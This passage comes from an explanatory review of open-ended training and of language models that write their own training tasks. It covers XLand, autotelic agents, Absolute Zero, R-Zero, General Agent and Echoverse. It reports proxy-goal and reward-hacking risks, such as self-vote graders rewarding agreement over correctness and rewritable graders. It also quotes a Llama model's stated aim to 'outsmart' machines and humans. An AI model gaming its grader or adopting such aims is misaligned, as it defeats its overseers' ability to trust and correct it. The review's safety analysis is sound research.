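According to Hughes and colleagues, AdA's developers found that adding tasks and enlarging the network each helped the agent generalize to more environments. This gives some support for larger task collections, but the tasks all came from one generator, so the result is more about the number of tasks than about distinct environments. But the agent's new abilities began to level off after about a month of training, which Hughes and colleagues attribute to the limited richness of the tasks and size of the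 network. They conclude that AdA was open-ended for about a month and almost certainly wouldn't have remained so with ten times the computation.

Work from 2025 and 2026 extends these ideas. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried to counter proxy goals with methods that choose levels by regret. Zeng and colleagues applied adaptive task choice to language models, using a rule for raising puzzle difficulty.

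### Trial and error on unfamiliar tasks

In one test, the XLand agent had no ready solution. It had to arrange three cubes so that the black and yellow ones were each near the purple one but not near each other. The answer is a line with purple in the middle. The agent first pushed all three together, looked at the result and moved them again. It repeated this until it happened on a correct arrangement after about 50 seconds. It then stopped moving the cubes, although it received no signal that it had earned a reward.

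In another test, the agent had to get near a pyramid on an upper floor, but the world had no ramp, a situation that could never occur in training. The agent walked around looking for a way up and began throwing objects. One slab landed against the upper floor. The agent used a device that freezes objects to hold the slab in place, then walked up it.

The agent kept acting after failures and stopped after success, which fits the definition of persistence. The second case also involved a new route. Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agent may have been looking for a ramp under the objects, or may have had a general habit of disturbing things when it didn't know what to do. Either could lead to a lucky throw, and they don't claim that the agent planned to build a ramp. These are selected examples, with no count of how often the agent behaved this way or failed.

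The habit of experimenting may not have come from task variety alone. In the first two of five rounds of training, the agent earned a reward for meeting its goal, then for undoing it, then for meeting it again. This encouraged it to keep changing things. Later agents began by imitating the best agent from the previous round. Without this reward, agents scored on significantly fewer tasks early in training. The researchers suggest that experimentation may have emerged from open-ended learning, but they didn't test whether it would also appear with varied tasks and an ordinary reward throughout.

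The agents also didn't have to decide whether to give up. An XLand attempt lasted 900 steps whatever the agent did, and the testers decided how many trials AdA got. An agent could stand still, but it couldn't end the task or report that it was impossible. A flight-booking agent can do both, so it can stop too early.

### A supplied goal in a single world

XLand gives better evidence of flexible goal pursuit than CoinRun because the goal changed from task to task. An agent that always collected purple spheres would fail whenever the formula specified a different goal. The agent had to use the formula to do well, and it did so even for combinations it had never encountered. This resembles the general procedure in the storage argument, which takes a short description of a goal and pursues that goal.

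But the formula also defined the reward exactly, so on every task, in training and in testing, an agent that tried to satisfy the formula would have acted identically to one that tried to obtain reward. In the earlier equation, $p$ was zero for these two goals, so XLand's enormous variety could not favour either. People's requests rarely define success so completely. "Find me a cheap flight", for example, leaves out most of what the traveller cares about, and a grader has to fill in the rest.

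All the tasks shared the same physical rules, and the agent always moved, carried things and used its devices in the same way. Objects came in three colours and four shapes. XLand was therefore extremely rich in tasks but narrow in environments by Zhang and colleagues' definition. An agent competent at so many goals probably contains a good model of that one world, as the theorem of Richens and colleagues suggests.

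Even within XLand, the agent didn't always act on what its goal implied. In a game like rock, paper, scissors, each player held a coloured sphere and each colour beat one other. Against an opponent that always went for the yellow sphere, the final agent learned to steal that sphere but never deliberately picked up the purple one, which would have beaten it. The agent's physical tactics carried over to the game better than its reasoning from the rules did.

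These experiments suggest that varied goals can teach an agent to pursue new goals in a familiar world, even without pre-training. They leave open whether a pre-trained language model needs such variety and whether the skill would carry over to a world with different rules.

### Agents that set their own goals

In POET, PAIRED and XLand, software outside the learner chooses the learner's next task. An autotelic agent (from the Greek for "self" and "goal") makes that choice itself. The survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses the term for agents that generate both their own goals and their own learning signals. An agent that receives all its goals from outside, as XLand's does, isn't autotelic, even if it can pursue any goal.

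*Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022) divides an autotelic agent into three parts, which choose a goal at the start of each attempt, select actions suited to that goal, and score the outcome. In XLand, the agent had only the part that selects actions. The paper argues that learning many tasks is necessary but not sufficient for open-ended learning, because the agent must also produce its own goals.

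*Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* (Teodorescu and Yuan, 2022) discusses agents that choose their own goals in worlds described in text, with no external reward. An agent in a simulated kitchen might first try to open the fridge, then to take out an egg, and later to cook a meal. Choosing its own goals lets the agent form its own curriculum, which moves from easier goals to harder ones until it has mastered everything achievable. A good agent would ignore random or impossible goals and use old skills as steps towards new ones.

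An agent that chooses its own goals still has to find tasks it can learn from. If it rewarded itself for every success, it could open the same fridge over and over, and if it sought only difficulty, it could spend its time on impossible tasks. It needs some estimate of what it can learn next, for which POET uses score limits and PAIRED uses regret. The agent also grades itself, so a mistaken belief that it has succeeded can become part of what it learns.

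Choosing goals and pursuing them are also separate abilities. An autotelic agent that drops one goal for a more instructive one may be learning efficiently, but a user who asked it to book a flight to Oslo would want it to keep working on the booking. Training that rewards an agent for finding interesting goals does not reward it for preferring a user's goal to its own. Hughes and colleagues raise the related concern that open-ended systems in general are harder to guide than ordinary reinforcement learning agents, because they often have no well-defined objective that a designer could change and because they become less predictable by design.

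## Language models that write their own training tasks

The designer in PAIRED could only place a start, a goal and some walls in a maze. A language model can write programs, exam questions and simulated businesses, so it could in principle write a much wider range of training tasks for itself. Since 2025, researchers have trained language models on tasks written by the same model or another one, first with single questions and later with interactive environments.

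### One model as proposer and solver

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models on coding tasks that the models made up themselves. Each task consists of a program, an input and the program's output. The model solving it sees only part of this and has to predict the output, find an input that leads to a given output, or write a program that fits several examples and a short description.

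For the first two kinds of task, a round of training has four steps:

1. The software shows the model some of its earlier tasks and asks for a different one. The model writes a program and an input.
2. Python runs the program. The software rejects the task if the program crashes, returns nothing, uses a package from a list of risky ones, or gives different outputs on two runs. Otherwise the output completes the task.
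3. The same model attempts the task several times, and Python checks its answers.
4. The software rewards the model for both jobs and updates its weights.

For program-writing tasks, the model gets one of its earlier programs and writes new inputs and the description. Training started from a single example, a function that returns its input.

The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. If $\bar r$ is the share of attempts that succeed, the proposer earns

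$$r_{\text{propose}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \bar r=0 \text{ or } \bar r=1\\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the solver attempts each task eight times. The proposer gets no reward for a task that the solver never solves or solves all eight times. If the solver succeeds twice, the proposer gets a reward of 1 − 2/8, or 0.75.

One success would earn even more, 0.875, but a task that hard often produces no successes. If the solver's true success rate is $p$, the proposer's expected reward is $1-p-(1-p)^8$, where the last term accounts for the chance that all eight attempts fail. This reward is highest when $p$ is about 0.26, so the proposer does best with tasks that the solver gets right about one time in four. Unlike PAIRED, the method does not compare the solver with a stronger agent, so the proposer earns nothing for a task that is slightly too hard for the model.

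The same model acts as proposer and solver, and the proposer gets a higher reward when the solver fails more often. But training doesn't directly reward the solver for failing on purpose, because the update from each answer depends on whether that answer was correct.

The table shows average scores on three code benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks, none of which supplied training tasks.

| Starting model | Code before (%) | Code after (%) | Mathematics before (%) | Mathematics after (%) |
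|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 28.5 | 31.6 | 3.4 | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion | 51.2 | 54.9 | 18.8 | 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 52.0 | 55.2 | 27.5 | 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 56.6 | 61.6 | 23.9 | 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 60.0 | 63.6 | 20.2 | 43.0 |

Practice on self-written coding tasks improved the models' mathematics more than their coding in every case. Zhao and colleagues contrast this with the average rise of only 0.65 points in mathematics among six models trained on human-curated coding problems. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because four of the six started from an instruction-tuned Qwen model that already scored 37.0 per cent, close to the final scores of the 7-billion-parameter Absolute Zero models. The other two started from the 7-billion-parameter Coder model and gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, still far less than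 the 15.2 points gained from self-written tasks.

Some of this gain probably comes from skills the models already had. Before training, the 14-billion-parameter Coder model scored lower in mathematics than the 7-billion-parameter one, which suggests that its score understated its ability. On the plain 7-billion-parameter model, human-curated problems worked at least as well as self-written ones. Open-Reasoner-Zero, which is that model trained on 57,000 human-curated mathematics problems, scored 41.6 per cent in mathematics and 55.6 per cent in code.

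The variety of tasks made a larger difference than training the model to propose them. The plain 7-billion-parameter model scored 38.4 per cent in mathematics when trained on all three kinds of task, but 32.0 per cent with only output-prediction tasks. When it still wrote its own tasks but trained only on solving them, it scored 36.0 per cent. The comparison of task kinds is a small test of breadth within one environment, the Python interpreter.

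Tasks that ask for a program's input also reward persistence. In one example, the model tried an input, worked through the program in its written reasoning, found that the output didn't match, and tried several more inputs until one worked. Replies grew longest on these tasks during training. Zhao and colleagues did not test whether the habit carried over to an environment that responds to the model's actions.

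### When the model also marks its own work

Python can't check the answer to a question written in words. In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) replaced it with a vote. They made two copies of a base model, a challenger that writes mathematics questions and a solver that answers each question ten times. The solver's most common answer counts as correct. If a share $\hat p$ of its answers match that one, the challenger earns

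$$1-2\left|\hat p-\tfrac12\right|$$

minus a penalty if the question resembles others in the same batch. A question on which five of the ten answers agree earns the full 1, and one on which only two agree earns 0.4. The solver then trains on questions where between three and seven answers agree.

Three rounds of training raised the average mathematics score of Qwen3-4B-Base from 42.6 to 49.9 per cent. Its average on three tests of general reasoning rose by 4.9 points, from 26.3 to 31.2 per cent, although the paper's abstract gives the gain as 7.54 points. With an untrained challenger, the mathematics score reached only 45.0 per cent, so training the challenger to choose questions seems to have mattered more here than in Absolute Zero.

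The vote became less reliable as the questions got harder. Huang and colleagues took 200 questions from each round and treated GPT-4o's answers as correct. The solver's most common answer was right for 79 per cent of the first set, 69 per cent of the second and 63 per cent of the third. By the third round, the grader rewarded a wrong answer on more than a third of the questions. On those questions, the solver earned more reward for agreeing with itself than for being right, so training favoured agreement as a proxy goal.

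The 4-billion-parameter model's mathematics score dropped from 49.1 to 46.5 per cent in a fourth round, and a 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after the first. Wrong answers are a likely cause of these declines, but the questions were also becoming more alike. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, measured the variety of two-word sequences in R-Zero's questions, which fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps. It later rose again, but mainly because the questions had become much longer. Training had led the challenger to make questions harder by making them wordier, without requiring deeper reasoning.

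Their own method, R-Few, gives the challenger up to five human-written questions as examples and mixes such questions into the solver's training. The table compares average scores on nine benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning. It includes SPICE, which draws both questions and answers from a large collection of documents, and General-Reasoner, which trains on human-labelled questions. The figures for Absolute Zero and SPICE come from SPICE's developers.

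| Method | Outside material | Qwen3-4B-Base (%) | Qwen3-8B-Base (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| Absolute Zero | Python | 46.9 | 52.8 |
| R-Zero | None | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| SPICE | Documents | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| R-Few | About 2,300 questions | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few | About 11,600 questions | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner | 232,000 questions | 54.3 | 56.0 |

The methods that drew on human text did best. Yu and colleagues think this is because a model's knowledge is fixed, so the questions it writes drift back towards what is familiar. The scores fit that explanation but don't rule out others, since human questions may also help by being clearer or having correct answers. When the researchers used human questions from one subject at a time, the model usually improved most in that subject, so the examples partly determined what it learned.

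Several methods build on this work. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the challenger and solver. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) leaves the challenger untrained but still takes its answers from the solver. *Dr. Zero* (2026) applies the idea to agents that use a search engine, and reports that these agents perform as well as or better than those trained on human-written questions.

### Generated workplaces

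A training task for an agent needs tools and an environment as well as a question. Prime Intellect's *General Agent* (2026) describes a system in which one model, the synthesizer, builds small simulated businesses. For a day spa, it wrote a database of services and therapists, tools for searching and booking, and a customer's request for a Swedish massage. It also wrote a reference solution and a grader. The software accepts a task only if the grader fails the original database and passes the database after the reference solution has run.

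The synthesizer then makes the task harder in steps, and GPT-5-mini attempts each version 20 times to measure its difficulty. The target success rate falls from at least 80 per cent on the easiest version to at most 20 per cent on the hardest. In the hardest spa task, a pregnant customer writes a misspelled request for several treatments, including a massage with soft pressure. GLM-5.1 succeeded in 22 per cent of attempts and usually failed because it booked the "Prenatal Massage", which the database lists as medium pressure.

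These checks show that a task has a solution, but not that its grader is correct. The grader for Sarah's task checks only that an appointment is booked in her name for the right service, so an agent that also booked her a facial she hadn't asked for would pass.

The synthesizer produced 4,504 tasks in 1,040 domains, and 78 per cent of the 8,159 tools appear in only one domain. The subject matter therefore varies widely, but every task consists of calling functions that read or change a database. Prime Intellect finished the collection before training any model on it, so the tasks did not adapt to the learner. The company hopes to train the synthesizer and solver together later.

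In a reinforcement learning run on all but the easiest tasks, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model's average reward rose from 30 to about 70 per cent, and its average number of turns rose from about 8 to 24. The reference solutions average about 15 tool calls if the four difficulty levels are equally common, so the model may at first have been stopping too early or making several calls per turn. Prime Intellect reports no results for this model outside the training tasks.

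The gains on outside benchmarks come from a different model, a Nemotron base model that learned to imitate 4,417 of GLM-5.1's runs. Its score rose from 18.9 to 52.3 per cent on a function-calling benchmark and from 0.6 to 12.1 per cent on tasks with real tool servers. Some of this improvement may come from learning how to format a tool call. Because the model learned by imitation, the results don't show how reinforcement learning on generated tasks affects performance on other tasks.

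Microsoft's *Echoverse*, published in July 2026, revises its environments when agents fail in them. Ten of the twelve environments imitate whole applications, such as email, banking and health records. The other two drill agents on a single kind of control, date pickers in one and search filters in the other. When an agent fails, the software checks whether the database, the application, the wording of the task or the grader caused the failure. If so, it repairs the fault, tests the repair, and undoes it if the result is worse. It attributes a failure to the model only if the failure remains after this process.

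Many failures were caused by faults in the environments. In a holiday-rental application, a broken guest counter blocked correct bookings. An agent could complete 48 per cent of the affected bookings before the counter was fixed and 78 per cent afterwards. In a chat application, the grader no longer matched the data, so the software could grade only 34 per cent of tasks. Correcting the grader raised this to 99 per cent. If the faults had remained, training would have given no credit for correct work, and an agent that kept trying would have received no more reward than one that gave up.

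Microsoft's main results also come from imitation. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to imitate GPT-5.4's successful runs improved from 36.5 to 67.1 per cent in the simulated applications. On real websites, which it had never trained on, its score rose from 66.5 to 71.5 per cent on one benchmark and from 40.5 to 43.4 per cent on another. Practice with date pickers raised its score on unfamiliar kinds of date picker from 34.0 to 54.0 per cent.

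Increasing the number of recorded runs from 6,400 to 20,000 in the same environments barely changed the score on the first web benchmark and lowered the score on the second from 40.1 to 37.2 per cent. Adding environments helped more, and the score on the first benchmark was highest with all twelve.

Microsoft then trained the model by reinforcement learning in five of the environments. Its score on 125 held-out tasks rose from 58 to 69 per cent, or by about 14 tasks, but the tasks were set in familiar environments. Microsoft says that this stage taught the model when to stop, when to recover and when to give up. The company does not report how often the model did each of these, which would be direct evidence about persistence.

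All these systems leave out tasks that no available checker can judge. Absolute Zero rejects programs with random outputs because their answers are hard to verify, and Huang and colleagues say their method is difficult to apply to creative writing or conversation. A plan for an enjoyable weekend in Oslo would be hard to check for the same reason. These studies measured grading errors and repetitive questions, but not what a model fails to learn because it never practises such tasks.

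### Choosing practice and having goals

Choosing useful practice is a skill that could apply in any domain. A model that has learned to write programs of the right difficulty to practice on might also be able to find suitable exercises in spreadsheets or flight booking. Repeatedly rewarding the model for choosing useful practice could make setting objectives a general habit.

This differs from adopting a lasting goal. Suppose a proposer with Absolute Zero's reward had to choose flight bookings to practise. A booking that the solver completed in two of eight attempts would earn 0.75, but the same booking would earn nothing once the solver completed it every time, so the proposer would do better to choose a different one. The reward also covers only the current round. Training could still produce longer-lasting goals as a side effect, but the method neither requires nor rewards them.

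Current models also choose goals differently from people when they haven't been trained to choose well. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with 175 people in a potion-brewing game. Each of six potions requires two or four ingredients in a particular order, and knowing some recipes helps with learning others. After a short practice stage, players get 144 turns, and on each one they pick a potion, try a recipe and learn whether it worked. A surprise test then covers all six potions, plus two new ones whose recipes players can work out from the others.

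People gradually learned different recipes and often cycled back through them. They succeeded in 40 per cent of their turns and correctly answered 64 per cent of the test questions on the six potions. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B did better than people during the game but worse on the test, because they tended to find one recipe and keep using it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly throughout, as did Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model that learned nearly all six recipes and moved between potions much as people did.

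Molinaro and colleagues describe the repeated use of a known recipe as a form of reward hacking, but it shows a lack of exploration more clearly than a wrong goal. The models brewed the potion they had chosen, so they were not exploiting a flaw in the grader. Nobody had told them to learn every recipe, so repeating a success was a reasonable way to get positive feedback.

Asking models to reason step by step improved their performance during the game, and it somewhat narrowed the gap between game and test for GPT-5 and Qwen3. GPT-5's choice of potions barely changed. Telling models to act like the human participants also had little effect. The main patterns held when acrobatic moves or invented words replaced the potions, although Claude did much better with the acrobatic moves. The study used only short experimental tasks and did not compare models with narrower and broader training, so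 it can't show whether varied reinforcement learning would make a model explore more.

Several of these models behaved much like an agent that sets its own goals but keeps choosing the same one. Absolute Zero would give its proposer no reward for such repetition.

### Whether a fixed checker is enough

Researchers raised safety concerns about open-ended systems before language models began writing their own tasks. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, asked whether people can productively and predictably control the creativity of a system that keeps innovating. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) argues that guidance that works early may stop working as the system changes, so people would have to keep updating it. It adds that the system's objectives can also change as its agents, tools and environments interact.

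Hughes and colleagues connect the problem to goal misgeneralization and to systems that meet an objective as written but not its purpose. They see open-ended search as an ambitious form of exploration and hope that existing methods for safe exploration, such as limiting an agent's side effects, will help.

Absolute Zero is much less open than the systems these authors have in mind. The model writes the programs, but Python always determines the correct answer, and the solver is rewarded only for matching it. Zhao and colleagues argue that grounding training in a real environment helps prevent the reward hacking seen with learned graders. A developer could also run all the programs in an isolated system to limit what a harmful task could do.

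But a fixed checker limits only what training rewards. Models with different goals can give the same correct answers, and Python checks only the answers, not the reasoning behind them. During training, the Llama model once wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment" and conclude that training on self-proposed tasks still needs oversight. One passage is weak evidence that the model had such a goal, but the checker would have given the answer the same score whether or not it did.

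The agentic systems give up part of this protection to cover more kinds of task. In General Agent, a model writes a new grader for each task, and Echoverse's software can rewrite a grader when it attributes a failure to that grader. If the attribution were wrong and the software loosened the grader, more tasks would appear solvable and the next model would train on incorrect grades. Microsoft reduces this risk by checking repairs against the application's database. Developers could also keep a set of human-written graders that the repair software can't change, but people would have to write new ones for each new domain in the curriculum.
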